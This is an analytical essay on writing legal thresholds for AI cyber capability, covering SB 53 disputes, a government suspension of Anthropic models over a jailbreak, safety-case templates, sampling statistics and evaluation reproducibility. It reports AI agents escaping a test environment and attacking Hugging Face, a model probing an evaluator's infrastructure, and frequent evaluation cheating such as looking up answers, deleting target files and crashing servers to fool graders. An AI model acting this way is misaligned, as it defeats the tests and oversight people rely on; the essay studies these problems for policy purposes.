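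To win a case over GPT-5.3-Codex, the state would have to persuade a court that the critics' reading is correct, that OpenAI's internal use was large-scale, and that its safeguards fell below the framework's High standard. If the court preferred OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to prove long-range autonomy, for which there is no accepted test. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny beside OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. Bad publicity is probably a greater deterrent than the fine.

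Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. A company can therefore also avoid a violation by promising less.

There are signs that companies do so. Gallagher, who sides with the Midas Project, reports that Anthropic's separate compliance framework, published shortly before SB 53 took effect, is much thinner than its voluntary scaling policy and sets risk tiers without binding safeguards. OpenAI made a similar change on May 28, 2026, less than four months after the dispute, when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds" there, but it lists no safeguards in the table of tiers and promises "appropriate" ones in the section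 on mitigations.

The passage the Midas Project relied on is in the older *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2026) still calls that document the foundation of its approach, but says it includes practices beyond what the law requires. Anyone bringing the same complaint under SB 53 about a later model would therefore have much less text to cite.

The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI was trying to escape liability. OpenAI wrote the new framework for the EU code as well as for SB 53, and a company whose models change every few months has good reason not to write every safeguard into a legal document.

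Precise promises also give a developer that runs its own tests a reason to want low scores when crossing a threshold has burdensome consequences. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original scaling policy, said in a passage quoted by Gallagher that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

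### What California has done since

The state attorney general's office wouldn't tell Nolan whether it was investigating the Midas Project's allegation. A week later, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability program.

Bonta's announced steps against OpenAI have focused on the attack on Hugging Face. His office opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on November 16 (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

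The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents were escaping the test environment. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about how closely it supervised such tests. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

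The caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Both are broad standards much older than frontier AI, and neither requires the state to show that a model reached a particular level of cyber capability. At an August hearing, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

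The attack also revived the question about internal safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment protections for large-scale internal deployment, which were also at issue in February. Later models carried out the attack, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex needed those protections, but they are meant for events like this one, in which models got out of a test environment.

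### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second dispute began at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, when Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the directive cited national security authorities and ordered it to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers but kept its other models available.

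According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company understood that officials believed someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get past its safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence. It had also seen a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

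Anthropic distinguished between a narrow jailbreak, which gets some prohibited help in particular circumstances, and a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. Before launch, its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organizations had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, and none had yet found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow one. It aimed to make jailbreaks limited or hard to develop and to catch attackers through monitoring, and it kept customer data for 30 days for that monitoring. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, nobody could release a new frontier model.

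The company didn't object to the government having the power to block a release, but it wanted officials to use that power through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." It said this order was none of those things.

Some access returned on June 26, and the government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI. It advised developers to consider whether they needed a way to check users' nationality.

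The government took a gentler approach to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released as a limited preview at the government's request. A request is faster than a formal order, and the two sides can adjust the terms as they learn more. But a request leaves a court with nothing to review and gives later developers no standard to plan around.

### The case for acting first

Most of the public detail about the June order comes from Anthropic, which had just lost two products and had a strong incentive to describe the evidence as weak. The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly, even if the evidence was incomplete.

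Fable 5 was already in use, and Anthropic put its reach at hundreds of millions of people. If the jailbreak had been serious, attackers could have been exploiting it while lawyers argued over what counted as serious. Aviation authorities sometimes ground an aircraft type within days of a crash, before investigators know the cause, because they can reverse a grounding but not another crash. An 18-day suspension is expensive but temporary, whereas an attack on hospitals or power stations might do permanent harm.

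Discretion has advantages too. The government may have intelligence about who is using a jailbreak but can't share it without exposing its sources. A letter detailing officials' concerns could also help other people reproduce the method if it leaked. The demonstration Anthropic saw may have understated the danger, because a jailbreak that turns up a few minor flaws in one trial might do much more for a skilled attacker who has weeks to improve it.

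These arguments justify a short suspension on incomplete evidence better than they justify the order the government issued. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a hospital's security team in Munich. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone, which cut off American criminals too, but also every defender in the United States. The need for secrecy also doesn't explain why the government couldn't show its evidence to Anthropic, which had already worked with the government on testing the safeguards and was best placed to fix any weakness.

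### What a published threshold would have changed

A published cyber threshold would not have prevented the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI already agreed to treat the model as High. The easiest remedy was clearer wording in the framework. If it had said that the safeguards applied "whether or not the model can act autonomously," OpenAI could not have appealed to ambiguity. If OpenAI had wanted the safeguards to apply only to models that can act autonomously, it could have written that, but it would then have needed an agreed test of autonomy with a pass mark.

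A numerical threshold still leaves room for argument about which models it covers. According to Gallagher, xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company justified the release by saying the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. But because the threshold was a number, outsiders could easily see the conflict without having to interpret a phrase like "large-scale".

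A capability test would not have settled the Fable 5 dispute either. A cyber threshold, such as the classified one under Executive Order 14409 of the same month, can help officials decide which models need strong safeguards. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 safeguards so strict that, by its own account, many users complained. The dispute was over whether those safeguards still worked well enough. That depends on how much a jailbreak unlocks, how hard it is to find, and whether the unlocked model offers attackers anything they can't get elsewhere.

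Testers can measure some of this. A law could let the government suspend a model if a jailbreak unlocked at least half of 100 prohibited cyber tasks and the unlocked model clearly outperformed the best publicly available model. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would probably have met neither condition. If the government had better evidence, it could have used the same test to prove its case to a judge in private, without publishing the jailbreak method.

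Such a standard would also make it easier to tell whether the government was treating companies alike. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, testers it had asked to attack one layer of its cyber safeguards found six complete universal jailbreaks, and the UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that its other protections reduced the risk enough and released the model. Four months later the government acted against Fable 5 over what Anthropic described as a single narrow jailbreak. The two outcomes might be consistent, because a weakness in the safeguards matters more when the model is more capable. That reasoning would also answer Anthropic's warning that the same standard would stop every new release, since the government could apply it only to the strongest models. But without a stated standard, outsiders can't tell whether the government reasoned this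 way.

Even a fast-moving dispute leaves time to gather some technical evidence. Before publishing its statement on the evening of June 12, Anthropic had compared the reported results with what other models could do. The check was rough and Anthropic had a stake in the result, but government testers with the same material could have repeated it over the weekend.

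## Turning a hazard into a test with a pass mark

Stelling and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of dangerous cyber capability as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Testers can't measure that directly. To turn it into a score, someone has to name an attacker and a harm, work out which abilities the attack needs, find tasks that use those abilities, fix the test conditions and choose a pass mark. Careful measurement won't correct a bad choice made early in this process.

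### Starting from an attacker

Company definitions differ in how much detail they give a tester. According to a table in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Microsoft's "High" level covers meaningful help to "a low- to medium-skilled actor" in highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A tester could recruit people with roughly that skill and see what they achieve. G42's threshold covers automating "powerful cyber offensive operations" that could cause critical damage. It doesn't specify who launches the operation or how much they can spend.

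What is worth testing depends on who the attacker is. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical official who must decide whether to allow a model's release. The official worries that the model could help ordinary software developers attack critical infrastructure, especially those who already work there. These insiders can program and know the network, so it matters little whether the model can research the target from outside. But they probably lack the ability to move from one machine to the next while running malicious code. Gekker and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether the model can write code that does this and causes damage, such as wiping a server, in 10% of attempts. The official could run the test against the security products that local infrastructure uses.

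If the official were worried about foreign criminals, outside research would go back on the list. Gekker and colleagues advise focusing on abilities that are bottlenecks for attackers, cover the hardest part of the work, or let an attack grow much larger. Their advice comes from experience building tests, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated it experimentally.

### Linking a claim to a score

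*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public account of the whole chain. It came out of the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Nuclear and aviation companies have long written them. The paper's template uses an inability argument, in which the developer tries to show that the model couldn't do serious harm even without safeguards.

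The argument moves from a vague claim to one that a test can support:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It can't make a "technical non-expert" as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.
3. It can't bring the non-expert up to an apprentice's score on two sets of CTFs, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them.
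4. It stayed below that score in a particular test, with the model's performance properly elicited.

The template's non-expert might be a data analyst with no security training who has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. Its apprentice has one to three years of professional security experience. Testers are supposed to set the pass mark by measuring how both groups do on the same tasks with only a search engine.

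Each step down the list depends on an assumption, and Goemans and colleagues call the ways it can fail "defeaters." The step from the first claim to the second assumes that the developer knows which attacks matter, but governments keep some methods secret. Nobody can write tests for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the template relies on monitoring for them after release and on a plan to take the model offline. The harm might come too quickly for that plan to work, and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

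The developer also tests the easiest attacks first, assuming that a model that can't help with those won't help with harder ones. That assumption seems risky as a general rule, because the tasks that are hard for models are often different from those that are hard for people.

The step to CTFs fails if the tasks represent real infrastructure poorly, and a developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks that its model does badly on. The human scores may also mislead, since volunteers in a study don't have a criminal's motivation. At the last step, testers may not bring out everything the model can do. For example, a state attacker might train it further on a private database of vulnerabilities, or the model might deliberately underperform during testing.

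Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. That would be a big improvement, because if five independent assumptions each had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five held would be only 59%.

The example in the template is out of date for the strongest models. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can now write and run the necessary scripts on demand. The chain of claims is still useful because a regulator can ask for evidence at each step.

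### Tasks that measure something else

A model can solve a task without having the ability the task is supposed to measure. Gekker and colleagues describe a capture-the-flag challenge in which the model had to read a file to find a hidden string. It wrote a command and the expected output, including the correct string, before reading the file, so the answer was evidently in its training data. In another test, a model had to produce output matching a file. It deleted the file, submitted nothing, and got a nearly perfect score.

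Some tasks have little to do with hacking. Several groups have tested models on challenges from CSAW, a well-known student competition, and one of those challenges mostly involves finding a way through a maze.

Internet access creates a harder problem. A model that can go online may look up a known vulnerability, so the test won't show whether it could have found the vulnerability itself. But without internet access, the test is unlike a real attack. New, unpublished tasks solve most of this, because there is no published answer to look up.

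### Irregular's capability levels

Once suitable tasks exist, someone has to convert successes and failures on them into a capability level. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025) sets out one method. Irregular sells evaluations, so it benefits if developers and regulators accept that test results can be converted in this way, but the method is simple enough to judge on its merits.

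The method requires tests that meet five conditions. Results must convert easily into a score, the capabilities tested must be clearly stated, the difficulty well defined, the environment controlled, and the conditions reproducible. Testers run each task several times and plot the success rate at each level of difficulty as a curve. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls below a preset rate, such as 10%.

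Suppose a model solves 98% of level 1 tasks, 80% of level 2, 45% of level 3, 14% of level 4 and 2% of level 5. Its capability is a little above level 4 if the preset success rate is 10%, but a little below level 3 if the rate is 50%. A law that refers to "level 4 capability" therefore needs to specify the rate as well.

The condition about difficulty is the hardest to meet. Testers often measure difficulty by how long a task takes people, but Gekker and colleagues point out that some cryptography challenges take hours only because a computer has to try every possible key. What is hard for people may also differ from what is hard for models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the question writers' difficulty labels were only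 weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. If cyber tasks behave similarly, a curve plotted against human difficulty could have bumps, and there might be no single level at which it crosses 10%.

A model's level on one ability isn't enough to establish a hazard. Irregular treats a threat as possible if the model meets any one of several sets of minimum requirements. A model that can only write convincing phishing emails can't break into a large company's network by itself, but the risk rises sharply if it also has basic skill in exploiting software and moving between machines. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the company's difficulty scoring to whole attacks while still scoring each capability separately.

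### Where to put the pass mark

Gekker and colleagues say a threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure, correspond closely to the threat, and be easy to resolve, so that experts who see the results agree on whether the model has crossed it. They want any arguments to happen while people are designing the test, because once the results are in, everyone knows which answer helps them.

A 50% pass mark is easy to understand, but it may be much too high if attackers can keep trying. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. One unnamed leading model succeeded in only 1.7% of attempts at a challenge involving misused cryptography. Each attempt cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average. On a harder challenge, exploiting a known flaw and moving through a network, it succeeded 4.16% of the time at $965 per success.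 Both are within the $1,000 budget that Goemans and colleagues give their non-expert.

The pass mark doesn't always have to be 1%. Irregular accepts that cost matters less when a failed attempt alerts the target or closes off the attack. It is probably better to set the attacker's budget, let the model make repeated attempts within it, and count a task as solved if any attempt works. Then "50%" means that the attacker can expect to solve half of such tasks within that budget.

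### What a result proves

Reaching the pass mark shows that a model can do tasks like those in the test under the same conditions. It doesn't prove the model would help an attacker, who may already have a free tool that does the same thing. A failing result is weaker evidence of what a model can do, since better tools or more money might have changed it.

Under the inability template, a low score means that the attack in question is of no concern, if the argument holds, but Goemans and colleagues don't claim that a high score proves danger. A law with a pass mark would impose duties on the basis of a high score alone, even though the test hasn't established that the model is dangerous. A regulator can learn little from either result about abilities that the tasks leave out.

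### Eighteen tasks out of forty

Suppose a law covers any model that can solve at least 50% of a large class of hacking tasks. A laboratory draws 40 tasks at random from the class, and the model solves 18, or 45%. The law may still cover the model, because its success rate across the whole class could be higher than its rate on the sample.

But the law is about the whole class, and another 40 tasks would probably have given a different score. A model that could solve exactly half of the class would get 18 or fewer out of 40 about 32% of the time. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of tasks, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are

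[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 18 out of 40, this gives about 31% to 60%. The model could be comfortably below the line or well above it.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian equivalent for small tests, because the usual error bars rely on an approximation that works well only with large samples. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the usual "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The usual formula is even worse when a model fails every task. If a model solves none of 20 tasks, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the test had proved that the model can never succeed, while the Wilson interval runs up to 16%.

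The obvious remedy is to test more. For a margin of 5 points either way, the laboratory needs about

*n* = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384 tasks

A margin of 2 points would take about 2,400.

Writing hundreds of tasks is expensive, so a laboratory might prefer to run the same 40 tasks ten times each. If the model succeeds in 180 of the 400 attempts, and the laboratory treats them as 400 separate tasks, the interval shrinks to between 40.2% and 49.9%, and the model appears to be below the line. This calculation is wrong because the laboratory has still sampled only 40 tasks, and repeating them doesn't correct for a sample that was unusually easy.

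Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of error. With *K* attempts at each of *n* tasks, the variance of the average score is

(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

where *V* is how much the model's success rate varies between tasks and *W* is the average variation between attempts at the same task. Repetition reduces only the part with *W*. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, endless repetition removes at most two-thirds of the variance. For 40 tasks like that, ten attempts each would reduce the margin from about 15 points to about 10, and a million attempts each would only get it down to 9. A score of 45% would still leave the question open.

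Related tasks cause a similar problem. If the 40 tasks came from eight programs, a model that understood one program well might solve all five of its tasks. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the margin of error on one reading test.

Legislators could avoid sampling tasks by naming 40 tasks in the law and covering any model that solves half of them. Repeated runs would be enough to establish a model's performance on this fixed set, which NIST calls "benchmark accuracy." But the test would not measure performance on the wider class of tasks, which NIST calls "generalized accuracy," and a developer could keep its model outside the law by making sure that it failed a few of the 40.

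### Who bears the doubt

Laws already deal with uncertain measurements, such as those of grocery scales and waste water. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international body for legal metrology, recommends writing down in advance how a decision will allow for measurement error. One way is to leave a gap, called a guard band, between the legal limit and the result an inspector will accept. A wider gap lets fewer bad items through but rejects more good ones. The guide treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision rather than a statistical one.

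With 40 tasks and a 50% line, the choice matters enormously:

| Rule | The law covers a model that solves | Chance of covering a model whose true rate is 40% | Chance of missing a model whose true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the score with 50% | 20 or more | 13% | 7% |
| Developer must show that the rate is below 50% | 14 or more | 79% | Under 0.1% |
| Regulator must show that the rate is above 50% | 27 or more | Under 0.1% | 79% |

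The model that solved 18 tasks is covered only under the rule that puts the burden on the developer. That rule covers nearly every dangerous model, but it also wrongly covers 79% of models with a true success rate of 40%. Increasing the test to 384 tasks would reduce that share to about 2%.

US energy-efficiency law divides the burden sensibly. In enforcement testing, the government must first test at least four units of a product in most cases, according to the rules reproduced by FindLaw. If the average is clearly good or clearly bad, testing ends. Otherwise the government tests more units, up to 21 in total, and then must decide. Under this plan, a product that exactly meets the efficiency standard has a 97.5% chance of being found compliant.

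Some manufacturers had been using this forgiving procedure to certify their own products. The Department of Energy told them to stop in its *Guidance Concerning Applicable Sampling Plan for Certification of Consumer Products*. A manufacturer must generally use either its sample average or a figure that allows for uncertainty, whichever is more favorable to consumers. Uncertainty therefore counts against the manufacturer in certification, whereas it counts against the government when the government alleges a violation.

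I think AI law should copy this. A developer that wants its model not to be covered should have to show that the true rate is below 50%, since it can pay for more testing and will profit from the release. A regulator that wants to punish a developer for a false declaration should have to show that the rate is above 50%. The case for putting the first burden on developers is weaker if coverage means a ban or a long wait for a license. Any second sample has to consist of new tasks because, unlike testing another refrigerator, testing another copy of the same model adds no information.

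### What the definition has to fix

A legislature can't yet avoid these details by requiring "best practice." In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments that closed in March 2026, the agency described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge." At a minimum, the definition has to specify:

- The task set and its version, including how testers choose tasks from it. The Wilson interval assumes a random draw and is no protection against a tester who picks convenient ones.
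- The tools, including whether the model can use the internet.
- The number of attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success each time will solve a task 67% of the time if it gets five independent attempts.
- The budget. Irregular points out that a task unsolved after $10,000 of computing is very different from one that the tester abandoned after $2.
- Scoring, including what happens when a model finds a shortcut.
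- Who certifies the result. Executive Order 14409 gives the Director of the National Security Agency the job of determining the threshold for a "covered frontier model," according to the text in the Federal Register (2026).

Testers who differ on attempts or budget can reach different verdicts on the same model, so the clause needs actual figures. A short version might read:

> (1) A model is a covered cyber model if, under the conditions below, it can solve at least 50% of Class C tasks, which are all the tasks in version 3 of the National Cyber Task Bank that take a median security professional between 6 and 12 hours. (2) An accredited laboratory, independent of the developer, shall test the model without its safeguards on 400 Class C tasks drawn at random, with no two from the same software product and none that a developer has seen. (3) For each task, the model shall have the tools in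 Schedule A, no internet access, and up to 20 attempts with a total computing cost of at most $1,000. (4) The model solves a task if any attempt produces the correct string and two reviewers confirm that it did not exploit a fault in the test. (5) A developer may declare a model outside this definition only if the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for the share of tasks solved is below 50%. It may request one further sample of 400 new tasks, which the laboratory shall combine with the first. (6) The regulator may penalize a false declaration only if the lower limit of that interval is above 50% in the regulator's own test under (2) to (4).

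Under this clause, a model that solved 180 of the 400 tasks would not be covered. One that solved 184, or 46%, would be covered, but its developer could ask for the second sample and have the model excluded if it scored 46% again. The clause allows only one extra sample because a developer that could keep asking would eventually get its model excluded by chance.

The figures are illustrative, and a real schedule would need more detail, such as how to price computing for a model that isn't on sale yet.

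Paragraph 2 is the most expensive part. If three professionals each spent about eight hours on every task to establish how long it takes, 400 tasks would require about 9,600 hours of skilled work, and the second sample would double that. A government that could afford only 100 tasks could still use the same clause, but a model would then have to score 40% or less to stay outside the definition.

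## Getting the same verdict from different testers and over time

Supporters of task-anchored definitions say that an auditor can repeat a developer's test and that equal scores mean equally capable models. Both claims depend on the test's settings, because changing them can greatly change the same model's score.

The number of attempts is the simplest example. Suppose a model has a 7% chance of solving each task in a set every time it tries. A developer that allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 7%. An auditor might allow ten independent attempts and count a task as solved if any of them works. The auditor should expect

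1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 52%

Under a law with a 50% threshold, the developer would place the model far outside the definition and the auditor would place it inside, though neither would have made a mistake. The gap disappears if the model always solves the same 7% of tasks and never the others, because extra attempts then add nothing. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes.

### How far a bigger budget moves the score

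Testers usually cap the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that a model can process in one attempt. Until recently the cap made little difference in cyber tests, because most models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular found that this was changing with the models of November 2025. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

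Success rates rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million. On that trend it would score 17.5% at 10 million, so three careful testers with these budgets could publish very different figures for the same model. The cost of a single run doesn't explain the low caps, since AISI's runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and none cost more than $60.

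*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model attempted each of 71 CTFs five times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving when they reached the cap, so none of the scores shows the most a model could achieve. By July 2026, AISI was reporting that the latest models improved further with more than 100 million tokens.

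Newer models also scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A law that fixed a small budget in 2025 would therefore understate the strongest models' abilities by more each year. Tests at that budget would still be useful for comparing two models fairly, but they would become less informative about what either could do for a well-funded attacker. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of success against budget, which shows what attackers could achieve with few resources and with ample funding.

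### A joint test by public institutes

Several government AI institutes have studied these settings together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The EU's AI Office and the UK and Australian institutes ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two openly released models, called E and F, on two public sets of CTFs. Cybench has 40 professional-level challenges, and Intercode has 79 that proved much easier. Each model got ten attempts per task, a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running commands and Python programs. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

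The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. A law whose only test was "at least 50% on a recognized set of hacking challenges" would cover both models or neither, depending on which set the tester picked.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected the two models differently. Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, but Model F's hardly changed, probably because its other settings already limited the randomness. (In their report's closing summary, Seah and colleagues write that Model F declined, which contradicts their detailed results.) If an auditor used one standard temperature for every model, some would score lower than they could for reasons unrelated to their hacking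 ability.

Rewording the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference to success overall. The models found ways around a missing tool, for example by running Python from the command line, but this took much more work. Without the Python tool, Model F's token use on Intercode rose about 120-fold. With a smaller token budget, some of those successes would probably have been failures, so a setting that made no difference in one test could still change the result in another.

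Doubling the token budget to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, which seems to contradict AISI's findings. This is probably because the models differed. Models E and F stopped benefiting from extra tokens before 1 million, as older models often did. Seah and colleagues suggest trying several budgets on a comparable model before each evaluation, and they warn that a limit that suited these two models might be too low for a stronger one.

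The exercise also shows how much the rule for counting attempts matters. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did so on 39. All of those tasks would count as solved if one success in ten attempts were enough.

Three institutes were able to run a common test, which is encouraging. But they used the first runs to make their set-ups consistent and then divided the variations among themselves. The results are therefore good evidence of how settings affect a score, but much weaker evidence of how much independent laboratories would disagree if each set up the same test from a written definition.

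### Passes and failures that don't count

Even when testers use identical settings, a score can include false passes like those Gekker and colleagues described. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report what the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in the logs of its own past tests.

On Cybench, GPT-5 found the answer in an online walkthrough three times, and an earlier OpenAI model, o3, did so once. Some models also found a solution string accidentally left in a configuration file. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o had to exploit a particular flaw to trap a server in an endless loop. It instead sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the automatic grader accepted this as a solution.

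CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, although attempts were much more common. Rare cases can still change the verdict when a score is near a threshold, because three false passes in a single run of 40 tasks add 7.5 percentage points.

More recent models often try shortcuts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked sometimes broke the rules of its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of these attempts inflated its published results, because its staff read the transcripts. Asking the model is no substitute for reading them, because models described their own cheating as wrong less than half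 the time.

A configuration error made one of AISI's tests impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. A tester who checked only whether the model found the hidden string would record an ordinary failure, because only the transcript shows what the model did.

Auditors also disagree about how common invalid successes are. Earlier audits of Cybench found cheating in 0.3% to 3.4% of runs. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 1,518 runs by 22 models and concluded that cheating inflates reported pass rates "far beyond genuine capability." The models may have changed, or the later auditors may have looked harder or used a broader definition of cheating. Until auditors agree on what to exclude, two of them could score the same logs differently.

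Faults in a test can also cause a model to fail when it might have passed. In the joint exercise, a keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py," which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The keyword search doesn't prove that the other faults caused failures, and the models could still have solved the tasks in other ways, but Seah and colleagues think the faults may have made the scores too low.

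A model can also end a task before making a serious attempt. Under one of the prompts in *Every Model Cheats*, Grok 4.20 ended 18 of its 23 tasks within six messages, and in 13 cases it used no tools. The researchers discarded the whole run because it contained no valid attempts. A regulator who saw only the score could have concluded that the model was harmless.

### One benchmark, different verdicts

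Cybench is public, so laboratories in different countries can use it, and they have done so in quite different ways. The Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models from Chinese and Western developers. The best, DeepSeek-R1, solved 25% of Cybench's challenges, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 22.5%. Partly on this evidence, the lab concluded in July 2025 that no model had crossed its "yellow line" for cyber offense, an early-warning threshold beyond which models need stronger safeguards and controlled release.

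The lab gave each model one run per challenge, with three chances to submit an answer, and ended the run after 30 messages. Successful runs in the joint exercise took 28 messages on average, so a 30-message limit would have cut off some of them. The lab calculated a "safety score" by subtracting the Cybench success rate from 1, so ending runs early made the models look safer.

Other settings affected the result. The models had unrestricted internet access, so they could have looked up solutions, as CAISI later caught GPT-5 doing. The lab chose prompts that gave only the essential information. For one challenge, an easier prompt would have revealed that a whitelist controlled which inputs the target accepted and told the model to exploit it.

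A longer test might not have changed the verdict, since models of that period usually did little better with bigger budgets. The lab deserves credit for publishing its settings, because outsiders could not have spotted these problems without them.

Anthropic got a very different result with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the model's system card, the model had a 100% success rate on single attempts at 35 of the 40 Cybench challenges. Anthropic left out the other five because of infrastructure constraints. It treated the benchmark as saturated, so the perfect score revealed little about how dangerous the model was. Anthropic limited the release to trusted defenders.

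OpenAI used CTFs in a third way for GPT-5.3-Codex, treating a pass on its own selection of challenges as necessary but not sufficient for the High label. A regulator could not use the results from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai lab to rank the models against each other, even though all three labs used CTFs.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the Shanghai report in February with *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They kept Cybench as a proxy for how much a model helps human attackers and expanded a second benchmark, PACEbench, to 32 environments with up to five attempts at each challenge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 0.335 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280.

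According to the text, no model solved any of the three challenges protected by web application firewalls, which block malicious requests to a website. But the table lists one solve each for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and a third model. If the text is right, the two leading scores should be about 0.27 and 0.21. These challenges are the most important part of the test for a definition that depends on attacks against "reasonably hardened targets." An auditor would have to resolve the contradiction, and could do so only from the logs.

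### When the strongest models get full marks

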